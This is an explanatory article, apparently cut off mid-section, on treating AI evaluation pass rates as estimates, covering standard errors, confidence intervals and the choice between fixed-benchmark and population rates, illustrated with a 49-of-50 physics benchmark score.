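# The pass rate of an AI evaluation as an estimate of an unknown true rate

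## Why a score from n cases is an estimate

In an AI evaluation, people run an AI system on a set of cases, such as exam questions, coding tasks or staged scenarios, grade each result as a pass or a fail, and report the share of passes. Developers use these scores to compare models, steer their research and decide what to deploy. A score is usually a single figure, such as 98%. A different set of cases of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different figure, and a second attempt at the same cases might have too. The score is therefore an estimate, and anyone who relies on it needs some idea of how far off it can be.

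The statistics for this are old, but their use in AI is recent and patchy. Miller (2024) set out the standard formulas for language model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and complained that the literature on evaluations had largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing experiments. Chandrahas (2026) writes in *evalci*, a paper about a software library for these statistics, that the dominant practice is still to report one accuracy number per model and call the higher one better.

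A *case* is one test item, which the system passes or fails. A *run* is one attempt by the system at one case. If a system passes k of n cases, its *pass rate*, written p̂ ("p-hat"), is k/n. The pass rate estimates the *true rate*, p, which is the unknown probability that the system passes a case. "A case" could mean one of the cases in this particular benchmark or one from the wider set that the benchmark represents. NIST, the US standards agency, asks evaluators to state which they mean in its *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). For now, we mean the wider set. Miller does the same, treating the questions as random draws from an unseen, infinite population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, calls this population the "question universe".

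### Forty-nine out of fifty

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from experts. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers turned the answers into numbers that are easy to check and hard to guess, then gave the problems to five AI agents, meaning language models equipped with tools. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the company's Codex software, solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access (p̂ = 0.98) and 46 without it.

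Chandra and colleagues put each agent through the full set only once under each condition, to save time and money, and warned readers that a model can produce different outputs on different runs. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds hardware, the test environment and the evaluation procedure itself as further sources of variation. The physics results contain a hint of this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems with the web and 46 without it, but they were not the same 46. On one problem it hit its output limit again and again with the web, and then solved that problem without the web. (The two conditions differ, of course, so chance may not be the whole story.)

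A score like 49 out of 50 therefore depends partly on luck, both in which problems the experts sent in and in how the system's attempts went.

### The binomial model

The simplest model treats each case as the toss of a biased coin that lands on "pass" with probability p. Write X = 1 for a pass and X = 0 for a fail. The average value of X is

1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p.

Its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is

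p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Now add up n such cases. The number of passes, k, has mean np. If the cases are independent, so that the result on one gives no information about the result on another once p is known, their variances simply add, and k has variance np(1 − p). Dividing k by n divides the mean by n and the variance by n². The pass rate k/n therefore has

mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n.

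The pass rate is right on average because its mean is p. The variance measures how much the pass rate scatters around p from one evaluation to the next.

Every case can be given the same p even when some physics problems are much harder than others, because p is the chance of a pass before anyone knows which problem will come up. In an example from Miller, a system's chance of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population of questions. The random choice of question then contributes a variance of 1/12, and the randomness of the attempt contributes 1/6 on average. Together they make 1/4, which equals p(1 − p) for p = 1/2. So the formula still holds when difficulty is uneven, as long as the cases are drawn at random.

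The same model gives the probability of every possible score. A particular sequence of k passes and n − k fails has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and one multiplies this by the number of orders in which such a sequence can occur. For 49 passes in 50 cases there are 50 orders, since the single failure can fall on any of the 50 problems, and the probability is 50 × p⁴⁹ × (1 − p). Statisticians call the full list of these probabilities the binomial distribution. It is the *sampling distribution* of the score, that is, the distribution of results over hypothetical repetitions of the evaluation. For 50 cases and a few possible true rates it looks like this:

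| Problems solved | True rate 90% | True rate 95% | True rate 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 60.5% |
| 49 | 2.9% | 20.2% | 30.6% |
| 48 | 7.8% | 26.1% | 7.6% |
| 47 | 13.9% | 22.0% | 1.2% |
| 46 | 18.1% | 13.6% | 0.1% |
| 45 | 18.5% | 6.6% | under 0.1% |
| 44 or fewer | 38.4% | 3.8% | under 0.1% |
| **49 or more** | **3.4%** | **27.9%** | **91.1%** |

A system with a true rate of 95% scores 49 or better in about 28% of such tests, so Astra's result would be ordinary for it. The result would also be ordinary for a 99% system. A 90% system would score this well in about one test in thirty. The score of 49 is therefore compatible with a range of true rates, and a user would notice the difference between them, because a 90% system gets ten times as many problems wrong as a 99% system.

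Even if the true rate were exactly 98%, the system would solve exactly 49 problems in only 37% of tests. Astra's lower score of 46, without the web, would not be unusual for a system with a true rate of 95%, which would solve 46 or fewer about 24% of the time. The same true rate of 95% could have produced both scores.

Each column of the table is calculated for one true rate and gives the chance of a score at that rate, so the table doesn't show that there is a 28% chance that Astra's true rate is 95%. Working out the chance of a true rate from a score would also require a prior view of which true rates are plausible.

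### The standard error and the square-root law

The square root of the variance of the pass rate is its *standard error*:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

This is the standard deviation of the pass rate over repetitions of the evaluation, which is roughly how far an observed pass rate typically falls from p. Since p is unknown, people use the observed pass rate in its place. Miller gives this form of the formula for pass/fail scores. *Unlocking Complex Visual Generation via Closed-Loop Verified Reasoning* (2026), for example, applies it to the share of 553 prompts that an image generator got right.

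For Astra the substitution gives √(0.98 × 0.02/50) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points. This may be too low. The standard error would be 3.1 points if the true rate were 95%, and 4.2 points if it were 90%. When a system near the top of the scale scores above its true rate by luck, the formula underestimates the standard error because it uses the observed score in place of the true rate.

The standard error is largest when p is 1/2, where p(1 − p) peaks at 1/4. In the same physics test, with web access, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 of the 50 problems and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27, with standard errors of 6.6 and 7.0 percentage points. Each score could easily have been three or four problems higher or lower, so the difference of seven is less certain than a bar chart would suggest.

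Adding cases reduces the standard error, but n is under a square root in the formula, so halving the error takes four times as many cases. At a true rate of 95%, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points with 50 cases, 1.5 with 200 and 0.8 with 800. It shrinks because lucky and unlucky cases partly cancel. The typical error in the *number* of passes therefore grows only in proportion to √n, and dividing it by n gives an error in the pass rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

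Benchmarks differ greatly in size, and the table below shows how size affects precision, assuming a true rate of 80% on each benchmark. HumanEval consists of coding problems, GenEval of the image prompts just mentioned, and MATH of competition-style mathematics problems. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Benchmark | Cases | Standard error at a true rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | 50 | 5.7 points |
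| HumanEval | 164 | 3.1 points |
| GenEval | 553 | 1.7 points |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.6 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.3 points |

MMLU has about 280 times as many cases as the physics set and is about 17 times as precise. Adding 150 problems to the physics set would be difficult because each one needs a specialist with a result that is too minor to publish and too hard to guess. Running the larger set would be affordable, since Astra's run with web access cost about $116 for all 50 problems, and 200 problems would cost about $465 at the same price.

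### What a 95% interval means

People usually turn the standard error into a *confidence interval*, a range around the score. The simplest formula, which Miller gives for large evaluations, is the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The number 1.96 comes from the bell-shaped normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The sampling distribution of a pass rate approaches that shape when n is large. Other formulas are better for small n, but "95%" means the same thing in all of them.

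The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method used to compute the interval. Imagine a thousand research groups that each collect 50 fresh physics problems of the same kind, test the same system and compute a 95% interval from their own score. The intervals will differ because the scores differ. If the method works as intended, about 950 of the intervals will contain the true rate and about 50 will miss it, and no group can tell from its own data whether its interval is one that missed. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1934, insisted on this point. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that any one published interval either contains the true value or does not, and that the 95% describes the long run of intervals from valid applications of the method.

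The 95% is how often the method produces an interval that contains the true rate. It is usually misread as the probability that this particular interval contains the true rate. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces the mistake to confusing what one knows before seeing the data (the method will succeed 95% of the time) with what one knows afterwards. Assigning a probability to the true rate requires a prior distribution, which is an explicit assumption about which rates were plausible to begin with. The resulting range is called a Bayesian credible interval.

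Many trained people misinterpret confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students and professionals read statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval. About 2% recognised that all six were false, and experience made no meaningful difference. A Spanish group later criticised the questionnaire, but roughly 50% to 80% of the first-year students in its replication still endorsed each false statement.

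When two groups evaluate the same system on separate sets of cases of equal size, the second score has only about an 83% chance of landing inside the first group's 95% interval, as Greenland and colleagues calculate for normally distributed estimates. The chance is below 95% because both scores contain error, which makes the standard error of the difference between them √2 times that of either score alone. This matters for AI evaluations because people rerun them and may also misread the interval as a forecast of the next score. A rerun that falls outside the old interval is weaker evidence that the system has changed than this misreading suggests.

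The share of repetitions in which a method's interval contains the true rate is the method's *coverage*. Actual coverage can fall well short of the intended 95%. For a test of 50 cases and a given true rate, one can calculate it exactly by adding up the probabilities of all the scores whose intervals contain that rate. If the true rate is 98%, the plus-or-minus-1.96 recipe gives an interval that contains it in only about 64% of tests. Most of the failures come from perfect scores, which a 98% system achieves 36% of the time and for which the formula gives a standard error of zero. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* makes the same criticism about small benchmarks in general (the CLT is the central limit theorem, the result behind the bell curve). For Astra's 49 out of 50, the recipe gives a range from 94.1% to 101.9%. A pass rate can't exceed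 100%, so the upper end alone is reason to look for a better recipe.

### What the model takes for granted

Everything so far depends on the coin-toss picture, and real evaluations depart from it in several ways.

The standard error formula assumes that the cases are independent. In the physics test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without it. Chandra and colleagues trace most of the gap to a set of linked problems on electronic structure, where the agent with web access made an early sign error and carried it through the whole set. Because the results of these linked problems depend on each other, the effective number of cases is lower than 50 and the true standard error is larger than the formula gives. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions share a passage, Miller found standard errors about three times as large as those calculated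 by assuming independence.

Each case also has to be a draw from the population that p describes. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks, treats its tasks as a sample from a "hypothetical super-population". The population is hypothetical because nobody drew the tasks from a list of all such tasks. The physics problems came from experts whom the organisers knew and invited, and checkable calculations are easier to write in some fields than in others. The pass rate can still be used to estimate p, but p is then the rate on problems that this kind of recruitment would bring in, which may differ from the rate on theoretical physics as a whole.

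The grades also have to be correct. Chandra and colleagues at first marked Astra wrong on several more problems. When they went back to the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were right. Without that check, the reported score would have been lower, and the standard error would not have reflected the mistake. Such an error is a *bias*, which pushes the score in one direction and doesn't shrink as cases are added. Greenland and colleagues point out that every statistical method rests on assumptions about how people collected the data, analysed them and chose what to present, and that the 95% confidence level holds only if those assumptions do.

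### One distribution behind the later methods

If the assumptions hold well enough, the standard tools require only the sampling distribution. The physics score can illustrate each tool with numbers from the first table.

We start with a significance test of the claim that Astra's true rate is no better than 90%. If the rate were exactly 90%, Astra would score 49 or more 3.4% of the time, and if it were lower, even less often. This 3.4% is the test's *p-value* (unrelated to the true rate p). It is below the commonly used threshold of 5%, so we reject the claim.

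An interval comes from running such tests on every candidate rate and keeping the survivors. Greenland and colleagues describe confidence intervals in this way, as the range of values that a test would not reject. A 95% interval usually allows 2.5% for luck in each direction. A true rate of 89% would produce 49 or more passes in only 2.1% of tests, so it drops out. At 90% the figure is 3.4%, so 90% stays in, and the lower end of the interval lies somewhere between the two. (The doubter's test rejected 90% because it spent its whole 5% on one side.)

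The same columns can help plan a test before there are any data. If the aim is a standard error of one point for a system that probably passes 95% of cases, solving the formula for n gives 0.95 × 0.05/0.01² = 475 cases. If the aim is to show that a system beats 90%, then with 50 cases and the 5% convention it has to solve at least 49, since a system whose true rate is 90% would solve 48 or more about 11% of the time. A system whose true rate is 99% solves at least 49 in 91% of tests. A system whose true rate is 95% does so in 28%, even though it makes only half as many errors as the 90% system. This chance of detecting a real difference is the *power* of the test. A sample-size formula reverses the calculation, starting from a chosen power and solving for n.

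## Choosing which true rate to estimate

Suppose a system passes 80% of a benchmark of 500 coding tasks. Its developer might use the score to make a claim about those 500 tasks, or about all coding tasks of that kind, most of which nobody has written yet. The uncertainty differs between the two claims, and for some systems it is zero for the first and large for the second. The evaluator therefore has to decide which claim to make before choosing a formula for the uncertainty.

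Each case in a benchmark has its own probability of a pass, which is the share of passes the system would get over very many runs of that case. Write pᵢ for the probability on case i. The *fixed-benchmark rate* is the average over the n cases in the benchmark:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n.

The *population rate* is the average of the same probability over the wider set of items that the benchmark represents, and it is the p of the binomial model. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues make the same distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). They use "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed benchmark and "generalized accuracy" for performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark.

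The two rates differ in what repeating the evaluation would involve. For the fixed-benchmark rate, it would mean running the same cases again, so the results would change only through chance in how the system does on each case. For the population rate, it would also mean collecting a new set of cases.

Miller's infinite population of questions, which he calls a super-population, implies the second kind of repetition. He assumes it so that an analyst can study the skill the questions are meant to measure, not just performance on those particular questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, takes the same view of most evaluations and names two exceptions. One is a driving theory test with public questions, where the aim is to know those questions. The other is a list of important open problems, such as P versus NP, where a solution matters regardless of how the system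 would do on similar problems.

### One score, two standard errors

The variance p(1 − p) of a single pass or fail has two parts, one from the choice of case and one from the system's luck on that case. If the cases are fixed, only the luck remains. With one run per case, the standard error of the pass rate is then

- √(average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n) for the fixed-benchmark rate,
- √(p(1 − p)/n) for the population rate.

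*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme example of a system that always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half. Every pᵢ is 1 or 0, so every pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is zero. The system scores exactly 50% on every run, and that score has no sampling error as an estimate of the fixed-benchmark rate. The usual formula still gives a standard error of 5 percentage points for 100 problems. That figure is correct for the population rate, because the number of solvable problems would vary from one draw of 100 problems to another.

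The table compares this system with two others that also have a fixed-benchmark rate of 50% on 100 cases.

| The system's chances on the 100 cases | Standard error, fixed-benchmark rate | Standard error, population rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on half of them, 0% on the rest | 0 points | 5.0 points |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 50% on every case | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |

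One run per case can't distinguish these systems, since a score of 50 out of 100 is consistent with all of them. The population column can be calculated from the score alone, but the fixed-benchmark column depends on how consistent the system is on each case, which takes repeated runs to measure. An evaluator with a single run can still use the usual formula for the fixed-benchmark rate, because any error will only make the interval too wide.

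Real benchmarks show the same ordering. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to NIST's summary, the 95% intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they also allow for the selection of the questions. The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much wider intervals than necessary for benchmark accuracy. A mixed model, which adds assumptions about how question difficulty varies, narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy somewhat. If an evaluator runs each case several times and counts all the runs as independent, the interval can instead be too narrow for new cases, while still being too wide for the fixed ones.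 In the coding data from *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), both errors were by a factor of about two.

The choice of true rate can also change the conclusion about which of two models is better. NIST found pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond with significantly different benchmark accuracy but no significant difference in generalized accuracy. Wang illustrates how this can happen with two deterministic systems that answer 100 true-or-false questions. System A gets 50 right and system B gets 52, and any rerun on those questions will give the same result. On a new draw of 100 questions, though, the number that A gets right has a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of two is very weak evidence that B would do better on questions that neither system has seen.

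Published scores often come with an interval but no statement of which rate it is for, though readers can sometimes work it out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on many models, ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond and reported a mean score of 0.55 ± 0.03. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the mean covers 3,168 answers. Chance variation between runs would be largest if the model had a 55% chance of answering each question correctly, and even then it would give a standard error of only 0.9 points. The ±3 points must therefore mostly reflect the choice of questions, which means the interval is for the population rate.

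That interval is the wrong one for judging the gap between this score and the model's published score on GPQA Diamond, which the same page gives as 65%, ten points higher. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings. Both scores come from the same benchmark, so an unlucky draw of questions can't explain the gap. Checking whether luck in the runs could explain it requires an interval for the fixed-benchmark rate.

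### When the benchmark itself is the subject

A serious objection to making the population rate the default is that a score on a fixed, published benchmark describes only that benchmark, and the other questions it might have contained are imaginary. Everyone who runs GPQA Diamond runs the same questions. Ye argues that the fixed benchmark is the right target for anyone who reports performance on a published benchmark, compares two models on the same problems or audits a fixed collection. A repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so the spread in their difficulty isn't sampling noise.

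Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) strengthen the objection in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*. People who build test suites often deliberately include adversarial and edge cases, so the suite need not represent any super-population of user queries. New models also keep arriving, and the conditions of use change. An interval for the accuracy on a finite bank of questions still means the same thing after such changes, because it doesn't depend on where the questions came from.

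The objection holds completely for a fully deterministic system that runs every case. The pass rate is the fixed-benchmark rate, so the correct interval for it has zero width. Grading errors can still make the score wrong, but rerunning the evaluation would not change the score.

Few current systems meet that condition. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they pick their words. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6, unless the developer recommends another value, and other models at 0, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. At 0.6, a system can pass a case on one run and fail it on the next. Wu and colleagues cite measurements in which scores varied between runs even at a temperature of 0 with a fixed random seed.

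Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce uncertainty. In his example, a system takes a true-or-false test on which its chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across cases. At zero temperature the system always gives its more probable answer, so it passes every case on which its chance was above one half and fails the others. This eliminates the variance between runs but triples the variance from the choice of cases from 1/12 to 1/4, the same as the previous total from both sources. The standard error for the fixed-benchmark rate falls to zero, while the one for the population rate (with one run per case) stays the same.

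Lowering the temperature to zero can also change the true rate. If, at the normal temperature, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly across questions from 1/3 to 1, the average is 2/3, but it rises to 3/4 at zero. If nobody plans to use the system at temperature zero, the evaluator gets a very stable estimate of the wrong rate.

The objection fails altogether when the claim extends beyond the benchmark. Wang writes that Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, incorrectly computes its confidence intervals from the variation between runs alone. That is a little harsh, since such an interval can be valid for the fixed-benchmark rate. But it is too narrow for how well the agent handles command-line work in general, which is how most readers will interpret the score. A developer who claims only that a model is the best on this benchmark can use the narrower interval.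 To claim that the model is therefore the best for a particular codebase, the developer needs the wider interval and an argument that the benchmark resembles that codebase.

### Running only part of a benchmark

Large benchmarks are expensive, so evaluators often run a subset and use it to estimate the score on the whole. The population is then finite and known, and the evaluator can draw from it at random without needing a theory about where the cases came from. The mean of a subset chosen uniformly at random equals, on average, the mean of the full set, whatever the numbers in the set are. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) explains this result and traces the reasoning to Neyman's work of 1923.

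A subset also has a smaller standard error as an estimate for the finite benchmark than for an infinite population. The cases that the evaluator has run are part of the target, and only the remaining ones are unknown. For n cases drawn without replacement from N, one multiplies the usual standard error by the *finite-population correction*,

√((N − n)/(N − 1)).

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this factor in its theory of benchmark subsets. For a subset of 100 cases out of 500, the factor is √(400/499), or about 0.90. The table gives the result for other subsets of a 500-case benchmark, assuming a deterministic system that passes 80% of the cases.

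| Cases run, out of 500 | Correction | Standard error for the full 500 | Standard error for the population rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 5.4 points | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 0.90 | 3.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 250 | 0.71 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 400 | 0.45 | 0.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 500 | 0 | 0 points | 1.8 points |

The correction has little effect when the subset is small. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to differences between scores and gives a reduction of 5% when the subset contains a tenth of the cases and 29% when it contains half.

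The table assumes a deterministic system because the correction only shrinks the error from leaving cases out. If the system's runs are random, the error from luck on the cases it did run remains. Suppose a system's chances of passing the different cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it runs once on each of 100 cases out of 500. The uncorrected standard error is 5.0 points. Multiplying all of it by the correction gives 4.5 points, which is the standard error relative to the score that one full run would have produced. The standard error relative to the fixed-benchmark rate is 4.8 points, because two thirds of the uncorrected variance comes from luck in the runs and doesn't shrink.

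*AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which evaluates language models on a reduced set of financial transactions, states what its intervals estimate. It holds five sets of predictions fixed, and its intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of transactions. They therefore apply to those predictions, "not future inference runs or new populations".

Random subsets work fairly well. Ling and colleagues compared models' scores on a random fifth of each benchmark with their scores on the whole benchmark. The average gap was 2.1 points across 44 text benchmarks and 3.7 points across 10 agent benchmarks. A few subsets gave much larger errors, which affected all the models together because the same cases tend to be hard for different models. An evaluator who draws an easy subset will overrate every model on it, and adding more models will not average out the error.

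Two methods improve on a plain random draw. Ling and colleagues draw many random subsets and keep one on which a few cheap models score close to their average on a larger pool, which reduces the gap on text benchmarks from 2.1 to 1.7 points. Wu and colleagues choose questions one at a time, using earlier models' results, and correct the estimate for the unequal chances of selection. Their method needed as little as a fifth as many questions as uniform sampling for an interval of the same width. Neither method produces a simple random sample, so the correction above does not describe its error.

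A score on a subset that someone picked for its content does not estimate the score on the full benchmark. For example, Artificial Analysis includes a "hard subset" of 40 of the 70 problems in the science benchmark CritPt in its overall index. Those 40 problems make a legitimate benchmark of their own, but no correction factor can turn a score on them into an estimate of the score on all 70.

### Cases that nobody drew at random

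One weakness of the population rate is that its standard error assumes a random draw of cases, which benchmark builders rarely make. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling at all to choose their cases, and 7.0% used it alone. Another 12.3% relied entirely on easily available datasets. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 most recent public problems from a programming site, and they acknowledge that these are all the public problems from one period rather than a random sample.

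This kind of selection can distort a score. Bean and colleagues point to AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how well it solves the same kind of problem with larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, go further and deny that there is a true distribution behind most data in the first place. What people call the true distribution depends on which population they have in mind, for instance whether it covers ten years or twenty, and they usually leave that unsaid. Höltgen and Williamson would rather start from a finite population of actual cases, including future ones, and ask how some of them got into the sample. They take up a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng which, applied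 to passes and fails, reads

pass rate on the benchmark − pass rate in the population = r × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here N is the number of cases in the population, σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, and r is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the benchmark and being a case the system passes. The identity is exact and requires no assumption about randomness.

Suppose a system would pass 80% of a population of a million possible tasks, and a benchmark contains 500 of them. If the tasks are drawn at random, r is typically about 0.001 in size, and the formula gives an error of 1.8 points, which is the usual standard error. Now suppose that the tasks the system can pass were twice as likely to end up in the benchmark, perhaps because they are easier to write and grade. Then r is still only 0.005, but the system scores about 89%, nine points too high. With 5,000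 tasks chosen in the same way, the score would still be about nine points too high, but the standard error would be only 0.4 points, making the score look much more accurate than it is.

When nobody drew the cases at random, the most defensible way to read an interval for the population rate is to define the population narrowly, as the cases that the same people would have produced by the same process if they had carried on, such as more physics problems received through the organisers' contacts. If the cases they did produce are an ordinary batch from that process, the interval describes how much the score would vary from batch to batch. It doesn't account for the difference between the cases that process produces and the tasks a reader cares about, so for those tasks it is best treated as a minimum amount of uncertainty.

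For most evaluations, it seems right to keep the interval even though its assumption is false. A different batch of cases would have given a different score whether or not the cases were chosen at random, and a score reported alone doesn't show this variation. Reporting only the fixed-benchmark rate is honest, but only if the claims are limited to that benchmark. In the example of the 50 and 52 correct answers, the developer of system B could then claim very little.

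### Putting the target into words

An evaluator can settle most of this before running anything, by writing down the claim in a sentence and working through four steps.

1. Ask whether a new case, outside the benchmark, could count against the claim. If it could, the target is the population rate. If only the existing cases matter, it is the fixed-benchmark rate.
2. For a fixed-benchmark rate, name the version of the benchmark and the settings of the system, including the temperature. If the evaluator ran only a subset, give its size, how it was chosen, and whether the target is one full run or the expected rate over many.
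3. For a population rate, describe how the cases came about: who wrote or collected them, from what source, over what period, and what they threw out. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks authors to justify how they selected problems and, where the selection was not random, to discuss what this means for generalising. The population in the claim should be no wider than this description supports.
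4. State what would change in a repetition: the runs, the cases, or both. The standard error has to allow for exactly those things.

GPT-6 Astra scored 49 out of 50 in physics. The fixed-benchmark true rate would be the expected pass rate of GPT-6 Astra, in Codex with web access, on the 50 problems of TheoPhysEval. The population true rate would be its expected pass rate on unpublished, checkable research calculations of the kind that invited experts in theoretical physics would submit.

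## Computing an interval for one pass rate

If the cases are independent and the system runs once on each, computing an interval for the population rate requires only the number of passes, k, and the number of cases, n. Several methods exist, and their results differ considerably for GPT-6 Astra's 49 passes out of 50 in physics. The most popular method gives 94% as the lowest plausible true rate, while most of the others give 89% or 90%. The highest plausible failure rate is therefore 6% by the most popular method and 10% or 11% by most of the others.

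### The normal approximation

Statisticians call p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) the Wald interval, after Abraham Wald. It comes from a test that rejects a candidate rate if the observed score is more than 1.96 standard errors away from it, with the standard error computed from the observed score.

This last step makes the interval wrong at both ends. With Astra's standard error of 2.0 points, the score is four standard errors above a candidate rate of 90%, so the test rejects 90%. But a system with a true rate of 90% would score at least this high in 3.4% of evaluations, which is above the 2.5% cutoff, so the interval should include 90%. Above the score, a standard error of 2.0 points is too large, so the interval extends past 100%.

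Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage of Wald intervals and found it low and erratic. With 100 cases, a nominal 95% interval has 95.2% coverage if the true rate is 10.6% but 91.1% if it is 10.7%. Adding cases can also lower coverage. At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 cases and 91.9% with 40.

Their most extreme example is for a success rate of 0.5%, and it applies equally to a system that passes 99.5% of cases, since passes and failures can be swapped. Coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 cases and drops to 79.2% at 592 because of evaluations with exactly one failure. At 591 cases, one failure gives an interval that starts at 99.499%, just low enough to include the true rate, but at 592 the interval starts at 99.5003%, which is just too high. About 15% of evaluations of this size produce exactly one failure,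 and at 592 cases all of their intervals miss the true rate.

Textbooks usually add a condition, such as using the formula only if the expected numbers of passes and failures are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues point out that nobody can check this condition, because the expected numbers depend on the unknown true rate. They also prove that the rule doesn't work even for very large n. Among the true rates that satisfy the version with 5, the worst coverage tends to 87.5% or less as n grows, and for the version with 10 the figure is 92.6%. Raising the confidence level doesn't help either. With 45 cases or fewer, a 99% Wald interval has less than 99% coverage at every possible true rate, and with 20 cases its average coverage is 88.3%.

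### Wilson's interval

In 1927 Edwin Wilson published an interval that changes one thing in the test. It gives each candidate rate p the standard error that the score would have if p were the true rate. With z = 1.96, a candidate survives if

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 49 out of 50, the standard error at a candidate true rate of 90% is 4.2 points. The score is 1.9 standard errors from 90%, so 90% is in the interval. It is 2.03 standard errors from 89%, so 89% is excluded. Above the score, 99.5% is in the interval at 1.5 standard errors away, and 99.7% is excluded at 2.2.

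A little algebra finds the exact ends. Squaring both sides and multiplying by n gives

n(p̂ − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p),

and collecting the powers of p gives

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² ≤ 0.

The left side is a quadratic in p, which is negative between its two roots, so the roots are the ends of the interval. Writing k for np̂, they are

[k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²).

For Astra this is (50.92 ± 2.73)/53.84, or 89.5% to 99.6%.

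The derivation shows why the interval works well near 0% and 100%. As a candidate rate approaches 100%, its standard error shrinks to zero, so even one failure rules out the candidates closest to 100%, and the interval ends below it. Lower candidates have larger standard errors, so the interval extends 8.5 points below Astra's score but only 1.6 points above it. This asymmetry is appropriate because the true rate can be at most 2 points above a score of 98%, but it could be much further below if the system was lucky.

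The middle of the interval is (k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), which is the pass rate after adding about two imaginary passes and two imaginary failures. In 1998, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull used this to propose a simpler method, which adds two of each and then applies the Wald formula. The method is easy to remember, and Brown and colleagues recommend it for more than 40 cases because it is simple. But for Astra it gives 88.3% to 100.6%, so the user still has to cut the interval off at 100%.

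Wilson's interval is beginning to appear in AI evaluation. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) adopts it for AI agents that operate computers, which developers often test with only a few attempts. The paper describes the interval's coverage as close to nominal with as few as three attempts and scores near 0 or 1. That description is too generous, because with three attempts and a true rate of 94%, the coverage is 83%. Coverage can also drop sharply in larger tests. With 50 cases, the interval for one failure ends at 99.646%, so the coverage falls from 98.6% to 83.9% as the true rate rises from 99.64% to 99.65%. Averaged over true rates, Wilson's coverage is close to 95%, but it dips near the ends of the scale.

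### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson removed the dips in 1934 by dropping the normal approximation and using the binomial probabilities themselves. The lower end of their interval is the true rate at which a score of k or more would have a probability of exactly 2.5%. The upper end is the rate at which a score of k or less would have that probability. For 49 out of 50, the lower end solves

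50p⁴⁹(1 − p) + p⁵⁰ = 0.025,

which gives 89.4%. The upper end solves 1 − p⁵⁰ = 0.025, which gives just under 99.95%.

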